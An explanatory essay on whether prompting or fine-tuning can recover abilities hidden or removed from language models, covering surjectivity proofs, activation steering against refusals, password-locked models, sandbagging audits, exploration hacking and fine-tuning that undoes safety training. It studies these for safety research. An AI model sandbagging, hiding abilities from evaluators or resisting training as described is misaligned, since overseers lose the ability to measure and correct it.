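Programs are more complicated, because people can write a program without knowing what it will output. A short program can find the millionth prime number even if its author doesn't know it. So the person writing the prompt must supply either the answer or a method for getting it. Being able to supply a method matters for dangers that are largely computational, such as searching software for flaws, where a general method can produce results nobody had before. It matters less for facts that people can establish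 only by experiment, because no calculation will produce them without the data.

### When the user doesn't have to supply everything

In the lookup table example, the user has to supply everything because the transformer can only read the table. A capable language model, by contrast, can reason from general knowledge to things it never saw in training, and it can use tools to look up what it doesn't know. This difference is the best objection to the view that the distinction between eliciting and supplying a capability makes removal safe.

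Suppose a developer removes everything about beekeeping from a model's training data. A user who knows nothing about beekeeping can still get help with mites in a hive by describing the problem in a sentence. The model might work out part of the answer from its training data on insects and parasites. If it has a search tool, it can also find and read a beekeeping manual. Most of the missing content then comes from the manual rather than from the model's weights or the user.

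This reply fits how Lewandowski and colleagues describe reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The text that such a model writes becomes part of its own input, so they see its training as teaching it to search for better prompts itself, so that the user no longer has to. Hsu and Lai likewise mention document retrieval and tool use as common ways to extend what a model can do without retraining it.

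This reply is convincing, but it doesn't depend on universality. A random network is universal too, yet it would produce nonsense if you gave it the same sentence about bees and the same search tool. The capable model is useful because of its general competence, which differs between models. Researchers can measure this competence, for instance by putting the missing material in a filtered model's prompt and testing how well the model uses it. So the premise that any model can be prompted to do anything narrows to the claim that capable models need very little from the user, which may be true for only some dangerous tasks.

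The answer also depends on where the missing content is. A model with a search tool can look up a laboratory measurement that it can't infer, if someone has published it. A company can restrict the tools of a model on its own servers, but not those of an open-weight model that someone else is running. Someone who finds the right document may still use it incorrectly, particularly if they can't tell whether the model has made a mistake.

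Removal can still help in these cases by making a model harder to prompt into doing the dangerous task. A task that once needed only a one-sentence request might now require putting a textbook in the prompt, or at least searching for the information and understanding it. Better reasoning and better tools reduce that protection.

### The limits of ordinary prompts

The universality proofs allow unlimited memory, unusual forms of input, or weights chosen for the purpose. Research has found some limits on what prompts can make a given trained model do, although it's less clear how much these limits restrict today's models.

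Petrov and colleagues' main result, from the same paper as the lookup table, concerns attention. When a transformer processes a word, it divides its attention among the words it can see. A prompt placed before the text can take some of this attention, but in a single attention layer it can't change how the rest is shared among the words of the text. Suppose one word gets 60% of the attention and another gets 30%. If the prompt takes half, they get 30% and 15%, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. The prompt can therefore only push the layer's output in a direction that doesn't depend on the text, though the text affects how strong the push is. Fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, can change how attention is shared among the words.

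They tested this on very small transformers using *prefix-tuning*, which adds trained vectors at every layer and is more powerful than a typed prompt of the same length. One transformer had learned to sort numbers into ascending order. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning reached 0%. Another transformer had learned four tasks, which were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two to each number. A prefix could make it do any one of these with at least 90% accuracy.

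Some tests gave a larger transformer with the same training tasks it had never seen. With a prefix, it could sort numbers and then add one to each with 93% accuracy, because this combined two skills it already had. With a prefix for a task that required it to count how often each number appeared, it reached only 1%. In a smaller transformer, fine-tuning with the same number of adjustable values as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task, so a lack of adjustable values doesn't explain the failure.

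Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may be unable to add new ones. They argue that if prompts can't easily create harmful skills, the success of jailbreaks suggests that current safety training only masks those skills. This favors removing harmful skills over suppressing them, since a skill that was really gone would be hard to bring back by prompting.

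There are several reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The transformers were tiny, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether the limits apply to large models. Their prefixes were at most 12 vectors long, while a prompt today can contain whole books. The transformers had to answer straight away, whereas Qiu and colleagues' proof depends on letting the model write out its working. Even in theory, the limit on attention applies strictly only to the first layer, because a prompt's effect on one layer can change the attention pattern in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes change attention patterns significantly in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. Prefix-tuning still performed badly in those tests, so what it can do may really be limited, even if the limit on attention isn't the reason.

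A model can combine skills in more ways as it learns more of them. A transformer that has learned four tasks has few combinations available, while a modern language model has an enormous number. Some dangerous tasks may be combinations of skills that no developer would want to remove.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) take a more theoretical approach in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a prompt as evidence about which task from training the model faces, much as the work following Wolf and colleagues' theorem does. They find that for some target tasks, even the best possible prompt isn't enough and the weights have to be changed.

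*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest results for prompts made of ordinary words. It proves that no fixed transformer can learn every task from prompts of reasonable length, where the length may grow with the length of the answers but not explosively. Yu, Liu and colleagues see no contradiction with the universality proofs, which use soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose. They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the required answer does little to help a model produce a long answer it couldn't otherwise give, because the prompt's influence fades as the answer gets longer. If the prompt is far too long, the question has too little influence on the answer. Llama 4's rulebook worked even though it was far longer than the answers the model had to give. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the problem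 only beyond a length that depends on the model.

Yu and colleagues also show that finding the best prompt is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This worst-case result doesn't guarantee protection against attackers, who need only a prompt that works, not the best one. Automated searches often find such prompts, as the search that produced Llama 4's system prompt did.

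In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) treat language as a channel with limited capacity, through which the model has to work out the user's task. If the user's words carry too little information to distinguish between two tasks, the model must treat both tasks the same way and will get at least one wrong. Neither more training data nor a larger model can remove this error.

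Their example is a patient who reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10. If the true severity is a number between 0 and 1, patients at 0.41 and 0.49 both report a 5, although their ideal treatments differ. No model can do better than assume 0.45, which leaves a typical error of about 0.03.

This disproves the claim that prompting alone can solve every task, but it probably gives little protection against misuse. A user can often put more information in the prompt, and people have already recorded most technical knowledge in words, diagrams and formulas. The limit seems more likely to matter for practical skills that people learn by watching and doing. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory could reduce the problem by giving the model more information. A model with tools also gets more information when it looks things up.

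A further proof shows that safety rules can limit a model's answers. Suppose a doctor needs to hear that a case has a 90% chance of being urgent, but the rules don't let the model give a figure above 60%. The answer will be wrong even if the model analyzes the case perfectly. However, the proof assumes that the rules always hold, and a successful jailbreak breaks them.

Most of these limits concern tasks, which require a model to respond correctly to many different inputs. An attacker who wants a particular document needs only one output, and a prompt that produces it might exist even if no prompt could teach the model the document's subject.

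## Whether some prompt makes a model write any given text

The argument's opening premise, read as a claim about text, is that for any string of words, some prompt will make a model write it. Two proofs bear on this claim. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that networks built like GPT can produce every possible output. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that most long texts can't be produced by any prompt. These results are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about what an input can be. Neither proof settles whether a model can help someone do harm.

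### Why every output vector has an input

A transformer turns each token into a *vector* (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers, and converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether the middle step, which turns input vectors into output vectors, is *surjective*, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it.

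The answer depends on two common design features. *Layer normalisation* rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer does its main calculation. A *residual connection* then adds the layer's original input to the result. When a layer normalises first, as most current models do, the two features combine like this:

output = x + f(LN(x))

Here x is the input, LN is the normalisation, and f is the layer's main calculation, with whatever weights training produced. Since LN(x) is limited in size, so is f(LN(x)), however large x becomes.

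Suppose that x were a single number and that f(LN(x)) always lay between −5 and 5. Then an input of −1,000 would give an output, x + f(LN(x)), of −995 or less, and an input of 1,000 would give 995 or more. The output changes continuously with the input, so it must take every value in between. Larger outputs can be reached by starting with a wider range of inputs. For vectors, the proof needs a result from topology called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but it works for the same reason, which is that the bounded term can't cancel an input that can grow without limit.

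A chain of surjective layers is surjective, so the result extends to a whole GPT-style network. It holds for any f, so neither safety training nor data filtering can remove surjectivity. But as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, a function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective. Like universality, surjectivity is very weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

Some parts of a transformer can't always produce every output on their own. Without normalisation and a residual connection, ordinary attention leaves some outputs unreachable for a sizeable share of possible weights. The same is true of the small two-layer networks that transformers place between attention layers. One common type replaces negative numbers with zero and then takes a weighted sum. If all the weights in that sum are positive, the result can't fall below a fixed value.

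The theorem also assumes that the attacker can choose any input vectors, as in a soft prompt, whereas someone typing can use only the vectors the model assigns to its tokens. And it covers a single pass through the network, but a language model writes by feeding its own output back in. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails if the output vectors themselves go back in as inputs, because each pass can change a vector only by a limited amount and consecutive outputs therefore can't be very far apart. They therefore say that their theorems don't directly apply to prompt attacks on chatbots.

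They tested the theory on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by looking for inputs that would make it produce 45 chosen texts. Twenty were sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, and 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. They found inputs for all 45. However, they used one freely chosen vector for every token of the output, and they calculated each vector from the target text. GPT-2's training data predates the news of 2025, so the content came from the people running the search.

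### Counting the texts that prompts can reach

The opposing result starts from the fact that a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can't give more different answers than there are different prompts. Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and always picks the most probable next token. There are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of 10 tokens and 50,000¹² texts of 12 tokens. Even if every prompt produced a different text, these prompts would produce at most one in 50,000², or one in 2.5 billion, of those texts.

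This holds for any model, regardless of its training. Each token added to the text makes the share of texts that prompts can produce up to 50,000 times smaller, and each token added to the prompt can make that share 50,000 times larger. Once the prompt is as long as the text, counting alone can't show that there are texts no prompt can produce.

Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, which gives every text some tiny chance of appearing. But Meyer and colleagues note that if deterministic decoding can't produce a text, random decoding can't produce it more than half the time. To appear that often, each of its tokens would need a probability above one half at its step. That would make it the most probable token, so deterministic decoding would have picked it.

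They extend the count to soft prompts, which can carry much more information than typed ones. A soft prompt of m vectors can lead to at most this many different outputs:

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

Each vector contains d numbers between −r and r. The model can't distinguish values less than ε apart, so it can tell apart at most 1 + 2r/ε values of each number. The prompt contains dm numbers, so the model can tell apart at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) prompts.

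If V is the size of the vocabulary, there are Vⁿ texts of n tokens. Some of them must be out of reach once n is greater than

m × d × log(1 + 2r/ε) / log V

The reachable length therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond that limit, the reachable share of texts shrinks by a factor of V with each extra token. For example, if each vector has 1,000 numbers, the model can distinguish 1,000 values of each, and the vocabulary is again 50,000, the formula allows up to about 640 tokens of text per vector in the prompt. The simple count for typed prompts allows one token of text per prompt token.

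Meyer and colleagues tested this on several families of small open-weight models. They left the weights unchanged and searched for soft prompts that would make each model write a chosen text exactly. The texts included passages from old books and sequences of random tokens. With a prompt of fixed length, the search nearly always succeeded up to a certain text length, then quickly began to fail. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the text length at which half the searches succeeded rose almost exactly linearly as the prompt grew from one to five vectors.

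The predicted size of the limit was less exact. The simplest formula gave a limit 8 to 20 times as many tokens per vector as the searches achieved, depending on the model. A refined version, based on measurements of the shape of the space the models actually use, reduced this to 4.6 to 10.8 times. That is close for a bound based on so little information about the model, though the top of the range exceeds the factor of "less than 10" in the paper's abstract. Some of the gap may also be due to the searches missing prompts that exist.

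The paper also has a theorem that a transformer can produce only finitely many texts, however long the prompts are, so nearly all texts beyond some length can't be produced by any prompt. This theorem needs a stronger assumption, roughly that the model can't distinguish two prompts of any length if they contain a similar enough mix of vectors. With the round numbers above, the limit begins to exclude texts only at a length that is a number with more than 3,000 digits.

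To illustrate this limit, Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. The models copied almost perfectly up to a certain length and then failed abruptly. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the strings they failed on fit in an ordinary prompt and were vastly shorter than the formula's limit. A failed copy also shows only that one prompt didn't work. The experiment does show that even asking a model to repeat a long text isn't completely reliable.

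### Why the two proofs are compatible

Jiang and Haghtalab allow inputs of any size and unlimited precision, so there are infinitely many possible inputs and a counting argument doesn't apply. Meyer and colleagues assume that the numbers inside the model stay within a fixed range and that the model ignores differences below some size. Both assumptions are roughly true of a model running on a real computer, which stores each number with a limited number of digits.

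The GPT-2 experiment also ran on a real computer, and its result is consistent with both of the others. It used one vector for each token of output, which is well within the limit set by the counting formula. For someone typing into a chatbot, even the formula for soft prompts overstates what a prompt can produce, and the simple count of tokens applies instead. So the text reading is false if it means that a short prompt can produce any longer text. It is nearly true for texts of ordinary length if the prompt can be as long as the user likes, mainly because the user can put the text itself in the prompt.

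### What researchers have reached by searching

Counting gives an upper limit on what prompts can do. To find out what they do in practice, researchers borrowed the idea of a *reachable set* from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. A system's reachable set is everything that some input can make it do from a given starting point. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to examine whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state.

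Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurements in *What's the Magic Word?*. They took openings of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and searched for up to 10 tokens to add before each opening to make the model continue with a chosen token. They tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, which are now old.

| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | over 97%, all models |
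| One of the 75 tokens the model thought most likely | at least 85%, all models |
| A token drawn evenly from most to least likely | 46%, Falcon 7B |

In some cases, four or fewer tokens turned one of the model's least likely continuations into its most likely one. A text's low probability on an ordinary prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model won't produce it on another prompt.

These results concern one token at a time, though, and a single token is rarely dangerous. It's also unclear why the search failed for more than half of the evenly drawn targets. Perhaps no short prompt existed for them, or perhaps the search wasn't good enough to find one. A shortage of possible prompts can't explain the failures, because there are vastly more 10-token prompts than target tokens.

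More recent work has tested whether a user can control a property of the output instead of its exact words. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. When the request contained no examples, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. Even with the examples, the models often overshot the requested level.

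Cheng and colleagues had already checked that some input could reach the levels they asked for, so the failures show that a plain request can fail where a better prompt would succeed. Readers of the proofs can easily overlook this gap between what some prompt can do and what a person's own prompt does. The gap may be closing, since larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, covered more of the range than smaller ones.

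### Producing a text and giving real help

The proof that most long texts are unreachable is not reassuring, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. Harmful texts are written in ordinary language, which models are good at predicting. In the experiments by Meyer and colleagues, passages from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings did, probably because the model could fill in part of the text by itself.

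An attacker also doesn't need any particular wording. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences, and they argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. If a set of instructions has 30 sentences and each could be written in ten ways, there are 10³⁰ versions, and any of them would do. A proof that most strings are unreachable doesn't show that all of these versions are. The model in Soatto and colleagues' argument, however, has learned from text across the internet, so their argument gives little reason to think that a model could reach a meaning that depends on facts its developer kept out of the training data.

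The proof that every output has an input is an equally weak reason for alarm because, as with the lookup table, whoever builds the input must already know the output. Jiang and Haghtalab make this point themselves, with the example of a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text. They add that an input may exist that no one can find efficiently, but they don't think this offers much protection.

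A better test of real help is whether the user could have written the prompt without already knowing the answer. A one-line question that gets a correct and detailed protocol passes, while a prompt that someone could build only by working backwards from the protocol fails, even though the output is the same. Many cases lie in between. For example, a user might know how a useful answer would begin, and getting the model to start that way can make it more likely to continue. The rest of the answer then has to come from the model, so the prompt elicits information stored in the model.

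An important exception is an attacker who knows exactly what output they want but needs somebody else's system to produce it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for one common design of robot controller, almost any sequence of movements can be caused by some sequence of camera images or other observations. Someone who wants to crash a drone into a building may know the flight path but lack control of the drone. Similarly, an attacker could know which commands they want to run on a company's computers but need a language model with access to run them. Removing knowledge from the model does nothing to prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker isn't using the model for its knowledge.

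Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, for such cases and for safety in general, training a model to behave well isn't enough on its own. They contrast training with filters that check the model's output. The theorem applies to the network, and these filters are outside it. If a filter recognises and blocks a text, no prompt will get that text to the user, although a reworded version might get through.

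Researchers who test removal also need to distinguish between a model producing a text and having the information in its weights. GPT-2 produced sentences about events that happened years after its training, so an output can't prove that the information was in the weights. If researchers remove a fact from a model and then find a soft prompt that brings it back, using the correct answer to guide the search, the fact may have survived in the model, or the search may have written it into the prompt. A single vector has room for hundreds of tokens by the formula above, so the second explanation is a serious possibility. It becomes much less likely if the same prompt also brings back other facts that the researchers didn't use in the search.

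### Internal states that no prompt reaches

An attacker who has a model's weights can control more than its input, because they can also use activation steering to change its internal activity. Researchers often do this to test safety training. In some models, changing the activity along a single direction is enough to stop refusals, but this does not show that some prompt must have the same effect.

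Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering a model, which means changing its internal state directly, almost always puts it in a state that no prompt can produce. Earlier work had shown that different prompts almost always lead to different internal states. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, but the space of internal states is continuous, so prompts reach only scattered points in it. Steering pushes the model away from one of these points, and the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. Even if someone chooses the push so that it lands on another point, the states will almost certainly stop matching at the next token.

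Tests of this on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer recovered the prompt that had produced an ordinary internal state, but found no prompt that matched a steered state. The closest prompt was usually the original one, which led to the model's normal behaviour.

The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits its relevance to safety, because a prompt might put the model in a different state and still get the same kind of answer. Mishra and colleagues saw this in Llama 3.2 1B. When the prompt contained 32 or more examples of harmful answers, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its internal state had moved further from the steered one. The proof also assumes that the numbers inside the model are perfectly precise, although a test on a model with heavily rounded numbers gave the same result.

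A comparison on 572 harmful requests gives better evidence that steering can succeed in practice where prompting fails. Llama 3 8B answered 93% of the requests under a simple text attack and 99% under steering. A version with extra training to resist changes to its internal activity answered none under the text attack but still answered 91% under steering. The researchers counted answers by looking for certain phrases, so these figures measure how often the model stopped refusing, not how useful its answers were. They also tried only one text attack in this comparison, and a stronger one might have worked.

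A successful steering attack is therefore weak evidence that users of a company's chatbot could get the same result by prompting it. With an open-weight model, though, someone might recover a suppressed ability by changing the model's internals, even if no prompt could bring it out.

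## Experiments on whether fine-tuning removes an ability or hides it

Researchers can test whether a model has lost an ability by retraining it briefly and measuring how fast the ability returns. An ability that returns after a single example was almost certainly still in the weights, because one example can't teach it. In most of these experiments the ability returns quickly, so ordinary fine-tuning usually hides abilities without removing them. But retraining changes the weights, so a quick recovery doesn't show that a prompt could have restored the ability.

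### Small models with known skills

It's hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed an ability from a commercial model, because nobody knows exactly what the model could do beforehand. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by building small transformers with known skills. They compiled some from short computer programs and trained others on artificial strings of letters.

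In the main experiment, a transformer learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, training nearly always on the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b's. In one version, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. After this fine-tuning, it did badly when asked to count a's, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the old skill was gone.

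The skill was still in the network. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons, the network's small calculating units, restored its ability to count a's and damaged its new ability to count b's. A *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity, could also recover the number of a's. The network was still counting a's and then altering the result, a small added step that Jain and colleagues call a *wrapper*.

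Retraining the model to count a's took about 3,000 steps, modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had only ever learned to count b's. When the original training had covered the letters more evenly, the old skill came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Fine-tuning sometimes changed the old calculation. In one of the compiled transformers, larger training steps and data without the "add one" shortcut moved the network's attention away from the a's. But developers normally fine-tune with steps ten to a thousand times smaller than those in pretraining, and steps that small may not change the underlying calculations much.

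Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on small language models that write simple stories. They trained one model to write stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned it to leave the twists out. They pretrained a second model on stories without twists. They then trained both on stories with twists and had a separate model judge how many of the stories each one wrote contained a twist.

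| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Never pretrained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before retraining, the two models wrote twists equally rarely. After 30 steps, the model that had once known how to write them did so much more often than the other. After 3,000 steps the difference had disappeared, because the other model had learned the skill from scratch. Recovery alone is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning hid a skill rather than removing it. The evidence is stronger if the model regains the skill much faster than a model that never had it learns it. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, but other versions of the fine-tuning gave results in the same direction.

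### Models that act weak without a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on models with about seven billion parameters. The researchers trained each model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The resulting *password-locked* model solves programming or mathematics problems as well as it can when given the password, and otherwise answers as a model with one billion parameters might. Because the password still works, the researchers know that the ability is in the weights.

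They then tried to restore the ability without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought back an ability the model already had. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

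The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, performance often stayed well below what the password unlocked, no matter how many examples were used. This could be a problem for testers if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone available to write the examples.

Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's abilities in both programming and mathematics, fine-tuning it on solutions from either subject restored both. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password. On the multiple-choice test, unlocking spread less evenly between subjects.

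Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found a likely reason. In eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, the lock worked rather like a switch. They found the direction in which each model's internal activity differed between answering properly and underperforming, then set the activity along that direction to its normal value at a few layers. This restored at least 90% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions without changing any weights. In the model they studied most closely, accuracy hardly changed until the adjustment passed a threshold, then jumped.

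A direction found using school science questions also unlocked answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. The direction seems to depend on how the model learned to underperform rather than on which knowledge is hidden. If fine-tuning acts on the same direction, it is less surprising that one example can restore so much ability.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to do the hidden tasks especially well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. They also trained some tiny models with the lock in place from the start. These could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many examples.

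*Circuit breaking* locks an ability more strongly by training the model's internal activity, and not just its answers, to change when the password is missing. Le and colleagues' edits couldn't restore coherent text in a model locked this way, even though its makers had designed it to unlock with the password. So an ability may still be there when an attempt to recover it fails.

### Where reinforcement learning fails

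Testers who lack correct answers to train on can often still check whether an answer is correct. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works only if some attempts score higher than others. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden ability at programming and at explaining bugs. It did much worse on mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model was imitating hardly ever solved a problem, so there were few correct attempts to reinforce.

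Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that a model can also resist reinforcement learning on problems it could easily solve. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw a sign that it was in a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when the model saw the sign. In the most heavily trained version, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code barely improved the lower score.

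Whether reinforcement learning restored the model's performance depended more on how the model underperformed than on how reliably it did so. On biology questions with four options, a version trained to choose any wrong answer improved from 25% to over 50%, while a version trained to choose the shortest answer didn't improve. When every attempt at a question follows the same rule, every attempt gets the same score, so there is no difference between attempts for the training to reinforce.

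Fine-tuning on correct answers avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to find the answers itself. Using solutions written by a smaller model, it fully restored the hidden coding ability in about 100 steps. It undid a similar lock on biology questions in 10 steps. Jang and colleagues expected this because they had installed both locks with the same kind of narrow fine-tuning. Still, a tester who had used only reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

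### Prompting compared with retraining

Researchers have to try both methods on the same model to see whether a prompt would have found these abilities too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that did this. *Sandbagging* means doing worse on a test than one is able to. One team trained two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to imitate an 8-billion-parameter model under certain conditions. They mixed these with three models that did not sandbag, two of which had odd habits meant to mislead the testers. Another team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

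At first the testers could prompt the models and examine their internal activity but not retrain them. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of which contained Bible verses. Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, improved less under these prompts than some of the honest models did. The testers classified only one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar.

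Once they could retrain the models, training Cedar on a single correct example raised its scores above the level its password unlocked, and they correctly identified it as sandbagging. The other sandbagging model, Oak, hid its skill at hacking challenges. Prompting had raised Oak's score by 8 percentage points, while fine-tuning on one example, in a test after the contest, raised it by about 35.

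Retraining clearly raised scores more than prompting here, but not all of the gain came from hidden ability. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning had done more than unlock what was hidden. Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the honest models' scores by 10 points. On noughts and crosses, training on one example took most models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could replay the winning game it had been shown. A retraining test can therefore overstate what someone with only prompts could get from a model.

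The kind of retraining also matters. Training the models to stop refusing had no effect on the sandbagging, presumably because these models weren't refusing anything. Training on one task and testing on another worked for Cedar, which underperformed on almost everything, but worked much less well on a model that underperformed on only one kind of task.

Hidden abilities can sometimes come back in part without retraining. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that writing the start of a locked model's reply partly recovered the hidden ability, with no training or worked examples. On Greenblatt and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, worked examples in the prompt did not always restore full performance, but fine-tuning usually did. However, they had trained that model to keep answering badly even when its prompt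 contained a correct example.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they might seem about whether any model can be prompted to do anything. A password-locked model is designed so that some prompt brings the ability out. The contest tested whether people could find such a prompt without being told it, and for Cedar they couldn't. They had 160 hours of working time across five models and several methods, and a determined attacker might do better. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of jailbreaks because they made no special effort to make the models resistant.

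When there is no password, as with Jain and colleagues' story-writing models, a quick recovery shows only that the skill was in the weights. A prompt might not have been able to bring it out. That could matter a great deal to an attacker who can't fine-tune the model, though it doesn't matter to one who can.

### Why refusals come undone

The wrapper idea also fits refusal training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken refusals by accident. They fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary, harmless data. Before and after the fine-tuning, they sent the models 330 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-4 gave the highest score for harm.

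| Model and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one harmless dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, another harmless dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, one harmless dataset | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, another harmless dataset | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberate attempts to undo the safety training raised the share much more, to about 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama. But the accidental cases are better evidence of hidden ability. The harmless data didn't teach the models how to do anything dangerous, so the content of the harmful replies must have come from what they had learned earlier. However, GPT-4 scored the replies by how harmful they looked, and instructions can look dangerous without being correct.

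A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. Each model's two versions differed greatly in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful reply and much less after that. The safety-trained Llama opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

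Llama 2 without any safety training gave harmful replies to about 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when its reply began with one of the refusal phrases. A model can therefore learn to look safe by learning little more than to begin its replies with a refusal. Fine-tuning that changes those openings can then undo most of the safety training, which would explain why a little fine-tuning is enough.

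Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal later in a reply as well as at the start. This reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 42–57% to 3–5%. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the model's refusals less than before, but fine-tuning intended to remove them could still succeed.

Limiting how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of the model's replies worked better. After one deliberate attack, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 5% of the time with the limit and 89% without it. But the limit works only if whoever runs the training applies it, so it could protect a company's fine-tuning service but not an open-weight model.

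Newer methods extend refusals even further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as a standard method across three models, and that the effect continued well past the opening of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful content more clearly as a reply goes on, and a developer could use this signal to stop the reply partway through.

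Both approaches should make jailbreaks harder, but they still suppress the ability. They give the model more points at which to stop, and there's no sign that either one removes the knowledge it would have used to continue.

### When fine-tuning does erase something

Some of the best evidence on whether fine-tuning erases abilities comes from unintended forgetting. Current models still lose old behaviors when developers fine-tune them for a narrow purpose. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B acknowledged that a query wasn't about food 99.6% of the time before it was fine-tuned for nutrition questions, and 10.7% of the time afterward. The model may have lost the ability or merely stopped using it.

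*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) used facts about invented people to test whether fine-tuning removes knowledge or hides it. A model learned one set of facts and then another, and its accuracy on the first set dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then retrained it on half of the first set, and its accuracy recovered on the other half too. Nobody can work out one invented person's home town from facts about other invented people, so the model must have kept knowledge it no longer displayed.

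According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), knowledge that fine-tuning has hidden often returns after retraining on 50 to 100 examples, while restoring knowledge the model has lost takes extensive retraining on the full data.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out when each kind of forgetting happens. They also taught a model about invented people, in two sets called A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled those in B. Recall of set A collapsed, then partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, even though the model never saw set A again. Recall then slowly declined.

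They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which a vector k represents the person each fact is about:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

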